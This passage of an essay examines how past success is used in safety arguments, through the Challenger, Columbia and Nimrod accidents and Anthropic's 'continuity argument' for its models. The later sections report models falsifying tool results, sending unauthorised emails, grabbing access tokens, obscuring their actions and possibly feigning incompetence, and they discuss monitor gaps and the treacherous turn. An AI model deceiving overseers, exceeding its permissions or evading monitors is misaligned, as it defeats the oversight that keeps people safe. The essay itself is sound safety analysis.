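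But a common statistical method can make organizations appear to learn from failure when they haven't. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, generated random data in which every attempt had a 1 per cent chance of failing, whatever had happened before. They then used running totals of past successes and failures to predict each result, much as Madsen and Desai had done. In almost all of 1,000 repetitions, past failures appeared to make future failures less likely, and past successes appeared to make them more likely.

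Success appears to cause failure partly because of how the periods between failures are defined. From one failure to the next, the total number of successes rises while the total number of failures stays the same. Each period ends with a failure by definition, so the failure always comes when the number of successes is highest for that period.

Bennett and Snyder also tried the method on records of American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. The method showed strong learning from failure, but the apparent effect was about twice as large when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones. They then ran a simpler test of whether a hospital's next patient did better after a patient died within a day of a transplant. The next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with an average risk of about 1 per cent. The hospital could have been going through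 a bad period, so this does not show that failure makes surgeons worse. The test also covers only the next few operations and would miss slower learning.

Bennett and Snyder do not claim to refute Madsen and Desai, whose adjustments may have reduced the problem. But the rocket study is weaker evidence than it first appears, so we should not conclude from it that a lab learns little from success.

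KC, Staats and Gino (2013) found almost the opposite pattern in individual surgeons. They followed 71 heart surgeons through more than 6,500 operations that used a new technique. Surgeons did better after more successes of their own and worse after more failures, but they learned more from other surgeons' failures than from other surgeons' successes. KC and colleagues explain this by people's tendency to blame their own failures on circumstances, such as an especially sick patient, and other people's failures on mistakes that they themselves could avoid.

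The flaw that Bennett and Snyder identified can't easily explain the result for surgeons' own operations, because it makes success look harmful and failure look useful. Differences in skill are a more obvious worry, because good surgeons accumulate successes faster than poor ones. The result therefore depends on how well the analysis separates skill from learning.

Learning curves also count against the idea that success generally makes people worse. In many industries, the cost of making a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total production doubles. Suppose a lab's error rate fell in the same way, by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. After 1,000 similar tasks, or about ten doublings, it would be about a tenth of what it was after the first. But if each model release counts as one task, five releases are only a little more than two doublings, and the error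 rate would have fallen by about 40 per cent. Labs should therefore improve quickly at things they do thousands of times, such as blocking a familiar kind of misuse, and more slowly at judging whole new models.

The surgeons could also learn from success more easily than the labs can, because they performed the same type of operation repeatedly and a patient's recovery was fairly good evidence that they had performed it well. When a weak model does no serious harm, its developers may not know whether their safeguards prevented it. They might learn more from their competitors' failures, as the surgeons did, provided that the competitors publish enough detail. But a lab's staff may find it easier to see a rival's mistake than to admit that they would have made it too.

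## Accidents in which a good record stood in for a safety argument

Accident inquiries sometimes show how people use past success when they argue about safety, because investigators collect the memos, briefing papers and testimony behind each decision. Field studies can show that success changes people's confidence or performance, but they seldom show how it is used in those arguments. The losses of the American space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 are among the best documented. The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 is closer to the AI labs' situation, because the Nimrod had a formal safety case.

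### Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its seven astronauts, because hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and putty shielded them from the heat. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

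The design of the booster joint was in doubt before the shuttle flew. A test in 1977 showed that pressure bent the joint open, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close, and NASA engineers warned in memos of a catastrophic leak. On the second flight, in November 1981, gas ate 0.053 inches into one of the rings. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later NASA stopped counting the second ring in each joint as a reliable backup, but then waived its rule requiring a backup. The official who signed the waiver told the commission that people had thought of the boosters as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program."

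After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol produced the argument that justified later flights. It calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, a margin of about 5.5 per cent. NASA therefore recorded in its problem log that the damage was no reason to delay future launches. The design had not allowed any erosion, but now there was a permitted maximum, and every flight that stayed below it seemed to confirm the calculation.

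On a flight in April 1985, a sealing ring in one booster's nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. Only the second ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to him that if the analysis behind that maximum had failed for the nozzle joint, NASA should also have doubted it for the joints between the booster's segments, one of which later failed and destroyed Challenger. Mulloy answered that the leak test before the April flight had been too weak to reveal a bad seal, and that NASA had since raised the test pressure for nozzle joints to the level it already used for the segment joints.

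The stronger leak test also did harm by blowing holes in the putty. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 to 56 per cent when NASA first raised the test pressure for those joints, and to 88 per cent after a second increase.

On the night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers were worried about the cold. The managers compared the flights on which the booster's segment joints had been damaged and saw no pattern, since the damage had happened at temperatures from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit. But they left out the flights without damage. Only three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above had damage to these joints, while all four flights at 63 degrees or below did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones was about one in 300. Those four flights all came after NASA raised the leak-test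 pressure on these joints, but even among the 15 flights since that change, six of which had damage, the chance was only about one in 90. Challenger's joints were at about 31 degrees, so the full record of successful flights was evidence against launching.

The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted a growing risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time." But it found that the people who made the final decision did not know the recent history of the O-rings, or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had given in. If those officials had never heard of the damage, the rings' survival on earlier flights can't have reassured them. Poor communication therefore explains part of the decision, while past success explains the part played by lower-level managers, who did know about the damage.

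### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. He reports in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance at about one in 100, while managers gave figures as low as one in 100,000. At that lowest rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

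The 24 successful shuttle flights before Challenger's last could hardly settle whether the risk of losing a shuttle was one in 100 per flight or one in 100,000. Even if it was one in 100, there was a 79 per cent chance that all 24 would succeed. Someone who had started out thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up only 56 per cent sure of the lower one.

Better evidence was available from NASA's range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25. Feynman thought one in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure a little below one in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman pointed out that they rejected the historical failure rate yet cited NASA's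 history of success to support their own figure.

Officials had also misread the damage to the rings. On one earlier flight, gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius, and tests showed that a ring would fail only when cut a full radius deep. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a bridge designed to carry a certain load without cracking. If that load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack. NASA's formula for predicting erosion was little help, since some of the measurements behind it were double the values on its curve and others were half.

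NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the figure of one in 100 was much closer to the truth. But engineers did not all judge the risk equally well. Engineers at the company that made the shuttle's main engines put the chance of an engine failure at one in 10,000, while NASA's engineers put it at one in 300. NASA's managers estimated one in 100,000, and an independent consultant estimated one or two in 100.

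We also don't know whether success had made the managers so confident. Nobody had recorded their estimates before the first flight, and Feynman left open whether the figures were meant for people inside NASA or for the public. If the managers believed the estimates, they are good evidence of overconfidence but weak evidence of what caused it.

### Accepting damage and trimming margins

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the Challenger decision in a 1996 book. It introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed. As Vaughan describes it in *Astronomy*, engineers kept finding and fixing new problems with the O-rings until accepting the failures became routine. They followed every prescribed procedure, so the system didn't seem to them to be failing.

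This is more worrying than recklessness by managers, because NASA accepted the damage in its reviews, so requiring reviews and signatures would not have prevented it. NASA also broke some of its own rules, however. It required staff to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the commission found that higher levels apparently did not know about Mulloy's constraint.

Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, put more weight on success itself, arguing that repeated successes change people's beliefs about the chance of succeeding again. They say engineers and managers, whose goals partly conflict, "fine-tune" the system as they try to learn from experience, in ways that make success less likely, until something serious fails. NASA (2013), drawing on the engineer Henry Petroski, similarly says in its own magazine that success encourages engineers to reduce safety margins,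 both to save money and to produce more elegant designs.

NASA reduced its safety margin for the turbine blades in the shuttle's main engines. Under the original rule, it would approve an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failing. After inspectors found cracked blades, NASA gave up the factor of two and set the limit at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which a crack had already appeared. Some people also argued that a cracked blade should count as a failure only if it broke completely, a definition under which no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepts that cracks might grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them in time, but doubts that anyone knew this.

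When success leads people to normalize a deviance, they worry less about a machine that may be exactly as dangerous as before. When it leads them to trim safety margins, the machine itself becomes more dangerous, and its good record comes from a time when it was safer. An AI lab that normalized deviance would keep its tests but accept results that would once have stopped a release, while one that trimmed its margins would shorten the tests or monitor its models less closely. Outsiders could look for either change if the lab published its test results and procedures for each generation of models.

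### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost another shuttle in a similar way. The shuttle's external fuel tank was coated in insulating foam. The original design rules forbade the tank to shed any debris, because the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris damaged so many tiles on the first flight, in 1981, that NASA had to replace more than 300. Engineers said they would have found it hard to approve the flight if they had known this would happen.

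But the shuttle landed safely, and so did the next ones. Foam came off on most missions, and shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles. With each landing, staff increasingly treated the strikes as a maintenance matter. They classified the strikes as "in family", an official category for problems that NASA had met before, analysed and understood, even though NASA had not understood why the foam came off.

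The board compares NASA's engineering experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger departures from the design. NASA treated damage that had not led to disaster as evidence in favour of flying again. Similarly, AI developers could discount a new model's misbehaviour in tests because its predecessor had done the same without causing harm.

Some of the largest pieces of foam came from a ramp near the front strut that joined the tank to the shuttle. After a big piece broke off in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the matter without correcting the cause. In October 2002 another piece damaged one of the boosters. Photo analysts recommended classifying this as an anomaly, which would have required NASA to resolve it or show it was harmless before the next launch. Managers asked for a study instead and let its deadline slip until after two more flights, the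 second of which was Columbia's. Foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers were concerned, but managers decided the strike was no threat. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven crew members.

Before Columbia's last flight, NASA knew of only four times a large piece had come off this ramp. (Investigators later found two more in old photographs.) Those four were the relevant trials, though the managers may have felt that more than a hundred safe landings supported them. By the exact form of the rule of three, four harmless cases can't rule out a 53 per cent chance of disaster each time. Strikes by smaller pieces added some evidence, but NASA had never tested what a piece from the ramp would do to the front edge of a wing.

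The board lists "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices" among the causes of the accident, along with tight budgets, schedule pressure, and barriers that stopped engineers' concerns from reaching managers. NASA had strong reasons to want the foam to be harmless, and its record made that easier to believe. It's hard to say how much the motive or the record would have mattered alone. AI labs are in a similar position, since they would lose time and sales if they judged a model too dangerous to release.

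### Nimrod

Unlike either shuttle, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod surveillance plane had a safety case in the British sense. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people aboard died. Fuel had most probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe. The pipe and the fuel system had been dangerously close together for decades.

BAE Systems and a project team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Their job was to list the ways the aircraft could fail and deal with each one, so they should have found this one. In the official review of 2009, Haddon-Cave concluded that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, had undermined the work and reduced the safety case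 to paperwork.

The assumption made unfinished work seem tolerable. When BAE Systems handed the case over, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The assumption also affected the estimates. The hazard list included a fire in the part of the aircraft where this one probably began, but the analysts treated a fuel leak there as improbable. The Royal Air Force's own board of inquiry found that the Nimrod fleet had been leaking fuel dozens of times a year.

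The Nimrod's record included leaks but no fires of this kind. The analysts seem to have relied on a general impression of thirty good years instead of counting the leaks in the maintenance records. Reading those records carefully would have made them more worried.

Haddon-Cave recommended shorter safety cases that concentrate on the main hazards, written by the aircraft's operators rather than by contractors. He also called for an independent authority to oversee the safety of military aircraft, which Britain set up in 2010. But he did not blame the good record alone. Years of cuts and reorganization at the Ministry of Defence had shifted attention from safety to cost, and a team with more time and better leadership might have analyzed the aircraft properly even though it believed the aircraft was safe.

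The Nimrod accident is the best example of the third link, that excess confidence enters the safety argument. It also suggests that requiring a safety case is not enough to keep that confidence out. Writers who already think they know the answer can produce a long document without learning anything from it.

### Choosing cases by their ending

These accidents do not show how often a good record misleads people. Inquiries study organizations that had disasters, and we rarely hear about those that reasoned the same way and had none. Suppose 80 out of 100 organizations rely on past success to argue that their work is safe, the other 20 do not, and 5 per cent of each group have a disaster. Inquiries will examine five disasters and find an appeal to past success in four of them, although relying on past success made no difference to the risk.

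*Management Lessons from Mars* argues that we shouldn't assume a successful space mission had a flawless process, because the difference between success and failure can be subtle.

Hindsight is also a problem, because investigators know which of many warnings mattered. Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objects that someone playing Russian roulette knows death may be imminent, while NASA's staff believed they understood the damage. The staff judged one launch at a time, and flights with damage were often followed by flights without it. They also took other faults seriously, sometimes stopping launches for months to fix them. So their good record had not made them careless about everything. Its effect depended on how they had classified a problem when it first appeared.

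Some of the evidence predates the accidents, so hindsight can't have influenced it. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a memo that the company had mistakenly accepted a policy of flying "without fear of failure" while it looked for a solution. In 1999, more than three years before Columbia's last flight, an independent team told NASA that the shuttle programme was using previous success to justify accepting more risk. But we don't know how many equally worried memos and reviews concerned things that never went wrong.

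Feynman also tried not to base his judgment only on the part that had failed. The main engines had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, so he asked whether a close investigation would find the same weaknesses there as in the boosters. He found generally good engineering, and serious engine failures had become rarer, falling from 13 in the first 125,000 seconds of running to three in the next 125,000. But he also found the loosening of rules described above, which he thought closely resembled what had happened with the O-rings. This suggests that standards had slipped in more than the part that failed, and that they can slip for a long time without causing a disaster, since the main engines never destroyed a shuttle.

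*On the Edge* extends this approach with research on nuclear power. It looks mainly at what comes before and after an organization drifts towards its safety limits, whether or not an accident happens. Similar studies could be done on AI labs without waiting for a catastrophe.

### Organizations that stayed wary

Some organizations have done dangerous work for decades with very few accidents. According to high reliability theory, good design and management can compensate for inevitable human shortcomings. According to normal accident theory, complex organizations using complex technology will eventually fail. The Columbia board drew on both theories but thought neither entirely fitted the accident.

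In the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, a long safety record did not replace evidence of safety. The Navy set up the programme after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better technology probably accounts for some of the improvement.

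SUBSAFE is meant only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. For every part that matters to this purpose, the Navy requires records of measurements, tests or inspections that someone else can check. If the records are missing, the part does not qualify, however well similar parts have performed. When a repair disturbs such a part, the crew and shipyard must produce new evidence before the submarine dives again. The people responsible for cost and schedule can't approve a departure from the technical rules unless a separate technical authority agrees.

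NASA had safety staff, but nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference on the night before Challenger's launch. A 1990 government review found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee.

Researchers who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations in the 1980s and 1990s described similar habits. Staff treated small errors as possible signs of a larger problem, and in an emergency the person who knew most could take charge regardless of rank. NASA's reviewers did nearly the opposite with the foam, paying less attention to strikes once they had become familiar.

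These organizations are a useful comparison, but researchers chose them because they had done well, which is the same mistake as choosing others because they failed. Some may have been lucky, and other organizations with the same habits may have had accidents. Their technology also changes more slowly than AI, so a navy can certify a new submarine against rules developed for older ones, while a lab may not know what evidence to require for a much more capable model.

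Wariness can also fade. UT News' *Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes research by Polidoro and colleagues, who found that companies focus on safety after a serious error, at some cost to efficiency and innovation, but that this focus weakens over time and new errors follow. NASA made many changes after Challenger and later undid some of them. SUBSAFE tries to keep wariness from fading by retelling the story of the Thresher in its annual training, including to people born long after it sank.

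An AI lab that has never had a catastrophe can't learn from one of its own, as the Navy did from the loss of the submarine Thresher, but it could learn from other organisations' accidents. The Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which has never had a reactor accident, has trained thousands of its staff in the lessons of the Challenger disaster.

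## How AI labs cite experience with earlier models

Anthropic's risk reports explain why the behaviour of earlier models is evidence about the newest one, so outsiders can examine the reasoning and follow how it changed as the models grew stronger. In the Nimrod's safety case, by contrast, the aircraft's thirty good years were mostly a background assumption. Most of the evidence on how labs cite earlier models comes from Anthropic, and other labs may reason differently.

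### How the argument developed

Anthropic (2025) piloted the format in a report on Claude Opus 4. Staff concluded that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. They based this on the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to models they knew better, and their monitoring and security. They warned that weakening any one of these could increase the risk substantially.

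They compared it with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's staff and independent researchers had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous aims in Sonnet 3.7 and had seen no viable attempt at the kinds of sabotage that worried them.

The pilot also contains a cleverer argument from history. Opus 4 often made obvious errors on tasks longer than some tens of minutes, which made it an unlikely saboteur, but it could in theory have been feigning incompetence. Staff replied that reliability had improved gradually from one model to the next. If Opus 4 was faking, models must have suddenly become highly reliable and, at about the same time, become able and inclined to hide it. This is a good use of a track record because it relies on a trend in ability and doesn't assume that good behaviour will continue.

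Under the heading "Experience with prior models", Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) argued that people had used earlier models so widely, including for fairly high-stakes work, that any misaligned goals the models pursued consistently across many situations would probably have produced warning signs. The report said nobody had seen such signs, which suggested that Anthropic's methods tend to produce models without such goals. It concluded that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have them either, because it was similar to Opus 4.5 in training and ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of the same month repeats the passage.

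Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published in April 2026, introduced the name "continuity argument". The update concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic offered only to selected customers. The argument's starting point had also changed. In February, staff had stressed how widely people used the earlier models, but in April they stressed that those models could not reliably hide misaligned goals during so much use.

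In Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", the argument from experience with earlier models is one numbered claim among many. It takes up about one page, compared with about nine for the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the lab's oversight on purpose. Staff concluded from their experience with earlier models that they were "unlikely" to have missed severe, widespread misalignment. They also used "unlikely" for the conclusion from their direct assessment of the new models, but only "somewhat unlikely" for what they inferred from their training methods and from experiments in which they deliberately misaligned models. Judging by this wording, they gave experience with earlier models as much weight as testing the new ones.

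### The three premises

The continuity argument has three premises:

1. Earlier models could not have hidden serious misalignment while so many people used them.
2. Staff, users and researchers were watching, and none of them saw any.
3. Anthropic made the new model in much the same way.

Therefore the new model is probably free of serious hidden misalignment.

This inference is reasonable if its premises are true. It's also better than just observing that nothing terrible has happened, because it gives a reason to think a problem would have shown up. But each premise becomes harder to defend as models improve.

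### Whether earlier models could have hidden anything

Anthropic had direct evidence of what Opus 4 could not do. In one test, staff gave the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Staff cautioned that they might not have drawn out the model's full ability, but it failed by a wide margin.

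Less than a year later, the evidence was weaker. In the February risk report, Anthropic said Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. Staff found this concerning but did not think it undermined their conclusions. They also knew of no case in which Opus 4.6 misbehaved and seemed to be actively hiding it from a monitor that could read its reasoning. In April, they reported that earlier versions of Mythos Preview had, in rare cases, actively obscured their actions.

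The premise is about old models and these results are about new ones, but each new model becomes an old one in the next report. In April, for example, Anthropic relied on Opus 4.6 as an earlier model, arguing that it could not have hidden its aims. In February, the same model had worried staff because it was better at concealment than its predecessors.

The inability premise also rests partly on experience with earlier models. In February, Anthropic noted that Opus 4.5 had been bad at scheming subtly when testers tried to make it scheme, and inferred that Opus 4.6, which was not much more capable, would be unable to behave deceptively across all the tests without being caught. In April, staff cited the arguments in earlier risk reports that models up to Opus 4.6 could not do this. The continuity argument for Mythos Preview therefore relies on a claim about Opus 4.6 that relies partly on continuity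 with Opus 4.5. The reasoning isn't circular, because Opus 4.6 was also tested directly, but it depends more on evidence from earlier models than it appears to.

The record also supports other parts of the case. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run or score some of the tests on Opus 4.6. It trusted these models mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their work, but also because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected since its release. Staff were somewhat more confident in their pre-release tests because earlier models had not behaved very differently after release. If earlier models had been hiding something, all these arguments would be weaker.

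Suppose a lab has three arguments that a model is safe, each with a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. Now suppose that all three also assume models cannot conceal their aims, and that there is a 2 per cent chance this assumption is false. The chance that all three arguments fail is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

or about 21 times as high. Adding a fourth argument that makes the same assumption would hardly help.

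The first limitation Anthropic listed in August is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company also admits many of its other claims would fail if it were wrong about covert capabilities.

### The patient model

A model might also behave well only until it expects misbehavior to succeed, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Anthropic has discussed this possibility since the pilot. It first argued that such restraint would take stronger reasoning and awareness of circumstances than was plausible for models of that generation. In 2026 it added that such a model would probably not appear without "intermediate failures", in which other models tried something similar and failed.

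That second answer is a serious reply to Bostrom. Between models too weak to hide anything and models that hide everything, one would expect some that try to hide things but do it badly. Whether a lab ever sees one depends on how much ability increases between its models. If the range of ability in which models conceal badly is one and a half times as wide as the usual step between releases, at least one release must fall inside it. But if the steps were three times as large and the range could begin anywhere, the releases would miss it about half the time. Anthropic wrote in April that the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the steps between its previous releases.

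A lab can partly fill the gap by testing unfinished versions of a model during training, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Staff may have learned from such testing that earlier versions of Mythos Preview sometimes obscured their actions. One could argue that this was the intermediate failure they had been waiting for. Anthropic didn't read it that way, because the models seemed to be trying to finish difficult tasks, not pursuing aims of their own. That may well be right, but the answer to the patient model depends on someone recognising a warning sign, so it would help if the lab said beforehand what it would accept as one.

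### What counts as a warning sign

Anthropic's record included some misbehaviour. According to the February risk report, Opus 4.6 sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed, on rare occasions sent unauthorised emails, and aggressively acquired authentication tokens (digital keys that give access to other systems). Staff attributed most of this to overeagerness to complete the assigned task, and saw no sign of a further goal that the model would try to hide.

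So the record includes other misbehaviour, but not coherent misaligned goals. Treating such goals separately is reasonable, because a model that systematically worked against its developers would be much harder to study and control than one that cuts corners. But the distinction resembles NASA's category of "in family" problems. Once staff classify a behaviour as overeagerness, further cases look like a familiar fault and do not count against the record, even though a stronger model with the same fault can do more damage. Anthropic made this last point itself in April, when it noted that Mythos Preview's skill at programming and hacking made it better at working around restrictions.

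The premise also depends on how much people could see. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes an AI supervisor that, for more than 90 per cent of employees, checked at least a tenth of the code edits and commands produced by Claude Code, the company's programming tool. In one test the supervisor caught 91 per cent of 187 simulated subtle attacks. If it checked a random tenth of actions and caught 91 per cent of the harmful ones, it would have about a 9 per cent chance of catching a single harmful action. It would have an 85 per cent chance of catching at least one of twenty. (The real chances should be higher, because the supervisor also looks at what led up to each action it checks.)

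A person also has to see the alarms. The supervisor raised about 10,000 a week. A second AI model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a third summarised the rest for a researcher, who also read about 20 full transcripts. Staff had not evaluated the second model, so nobody knew how many real problems it discarded. Together with code review, security monitoring and user complaints, this process would probably reveal a model that misbehaved often. These checks are weaker evidence against rare misbehaviour in unusual situations, and Anthropic says its case against that is also weaker.

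The pre-release tests had also missed things. Anthropic's first tests of how Opus 4 responds to users with serious delusions were largely encouraging, but a larger study after release found that in long conversations the model often dropped its early objections and affirmed the delusion. With Opus 4.6, a test not designed to measure alignment found mildly concerning behaviour that staff had not expected from the main alignment assessment. Neither finding had much to do with sabotage, but both make it less reassuring that earlier models behaved after release as they had in testing.

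### Whether the new model is similar

The third premise, that the new model comes from similar methods, is hard to check. Anthropic notes in its scope conditions that even small amounts of further training can significantly change how well a model is aligned, so it expects nearly every new model to need at least a partial reassessment. If small amounts of training can matter this much, two models could be trained in nearly the same way and still have different dispositions.

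Some experimental evidence supports the other side. Anthropic's researchers have trained misaligned models to study them, and found that small changes to normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. In one project, they had to use heavy-handed methods to give a model a hidden objective, then train it further to stop it from revealing that objective. This suggests that a lab is unlikely to create a skillfully deceptive model through a small accident. But these experiments used models no stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, and in April Anthropic acknowledged that it had limited confidence in applying the results to Mythos Preview because that model was so much more capable.

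In February, Anthropic had said it was crucial to the argument that the earlier model was "not dramatically less capable" than the new one. Two months later, it was assessing an unusually large jump in capability. Staff kept the argument but gave it less weight, maintaining that the aspects of development that matter most for alignment were still continuous. In a footnote to that sentence, Anthropic says it redacted some content to protect its intellectual property. The company's technical employees and some outside reviewers can read the full version, but the public can't judge whether the similarities are the important ones. In the pilot, Anthropic also withheld its estimate of how much more computing power it had used for Opus 4 than for Sonnet 3.7.

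A lab that always compares a new model with the previous one can also miss how much its models have changed over several releases. One of Anthropic's conditions for extending the Opus 4.6 report to a later model was that training had grown less than fivefold since the last model the report covered. Two successive fourfold increases would each meet this condition but together amount to a sixteenfold increase. To guard against this, Anthropic also required that any later model's reasoning be less than about three months of progress beyond that of Opus 4.6. But each new report uses a new model as its reference point, so this requirement limits cumulative change only within a single report.

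### Signs of caution

These documents still seem to reflect concern about risk. In February, Anthropic said that the continuity argument could not show that all its future models would be safe. It also listed findings that would cast doubt on the report's conclusions, such as an audited model attempting something unexpected and egregiously misaligned. Staff had applied a similar list in the pilot and decided that the conclusions covered the slightly newer Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5.

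The April update is the best evidence against simple overconfidence. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, yet judged the overall risk higher than for earlier models because it was more capable and worked more independently. In Bostrom's story, the public saw the same kind of trend and concluded that risk was falling. Anthropic staff also disclosed errors in their training, monitoring, evaluation and security. They thought these errors posed no significant risk with Mythos Preview, but that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

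Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic corrected several passages. One had made a test of its monitoring system sound broader than it was, because the test covered only one important component. A company that only wanted to reassure people would have had little reason to disclose this.

Still, admitting that today's rigour won't be enough for future models is useful only if the lab becomes more rigorous before it builds them. Otherwise the lab could call its current errors tolerable in each report and leave the stricter standard to the next. Anthropic did eventually raise its overall estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

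### Signs of slipping standards

The conditions also changed between the pilot and the February report on Opus 4.6. In the pilot, "new concerning findings" from an updated alignment audit could cast doubt on the conclusions, but in February the findings had to be "major". The pilot also treated it as a problem if another major AI developer used a Claude model at scale and Anthropic could not or did not stop it. By February, Anthropic expected some other leading developers to use Opus 4.6, and the report no longer included this condition, though staff still assessed the danger of sabotage at such companies.

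Other edits made the list stricter. For example, staff added a numerical limit for the side-task test and said that discovering further weaknesses in their security could also undermine the conclusions. The looser wording may have been meant only to exclude trivial findings. But it's the kind of change to look for if one suspects a lab has begun to accept results it would once have stopped for.

Anthropic's policy notes (2026) contain an older example. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of capability tests three days after its three-month deadline. It judged that this and a few other lapses had posed minimal risk, and extended the testing interval to six months. Its stated reason, that rushing makes tests worse, is sensible, but NASA also had reasons each time it relaxed a rule, and a harmless breach makes a rule look stricter than necessary.

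The most direct evidence is in an appendix to the Opus 4.6 report. Claude Code usually asks employees to approve commands that are not on their permitted lists. Anthropic found that these reviews offered weak protection, and said this was probably because the overwhelming majority turn up nothing malicious, "leading to a low level of user caution." A majority of users also let the tool make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

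Here a lab reports that a run of harmless results has made its own staff less careful and weakened one of its safeguards. This explanation is a plausible guess, because nobody measured how caution changed over time, and the boredom of approving hundreds of commands a day could also have made staff less careful. The lab's account also doesn't show that the people who write the risk reports have relaxed in the same way, since they noticed the problem and gave the safeguard less credit because of it. But staff can have careless daily habits even when the risk report is careful, and an outsider who read only the report's main argument would miss them.

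### Other ways to use an earlier model

A lab can also compare a new model with a stronger one that it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance capabilities beyond those of the company's most capable model. For risks that depend on ability, such as help with making weapons, this is a stronger argument than an argument from continuity, because it requires no prediction about a more powerful system. If the safeguards are the same and the stronger model can't provide the dangerous help, the weaker one presumably can't either. The argument is weaker for misalignment, since a less capable model may still have worse dispositions.

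Google's rule that a history of little misuse can justify weaker safeguards depends on people's behaviour staying the same. But a more capable model could attract people who had no use for the old one. The history of attempted misuse also doesn't show what a model would do of its own accord, so it can't replace the continuity argument.

OpenAI's decision to wait for evidence from smaller training runs before its largest one is closer to Anthropic's reasoning, because it also involved inferring something about a larger system from smaller ones. But OpenAI was collecting evidence for a specific decision, and could design the smaller runs to test what it wanted to know about the large one. Past releases mostly provide evidence about questions that came up in ordinary use.

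### What outside reviewers found

During the pilot, Anthropic gave the redacted passages to METR, an outside reviewer, whose questions revealed that staff had misunderstood one another about how the company trained its models. Some of the training had probably discouraged Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 from revealing harmful information in their written reasoning. This matters for the continuity argument because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to check whether it is hiding something. A team that relied only on its clean record might not have found the problem. Anthropic had already moved away from such training in newer models, and says that its work with METR sped up some of the changes.

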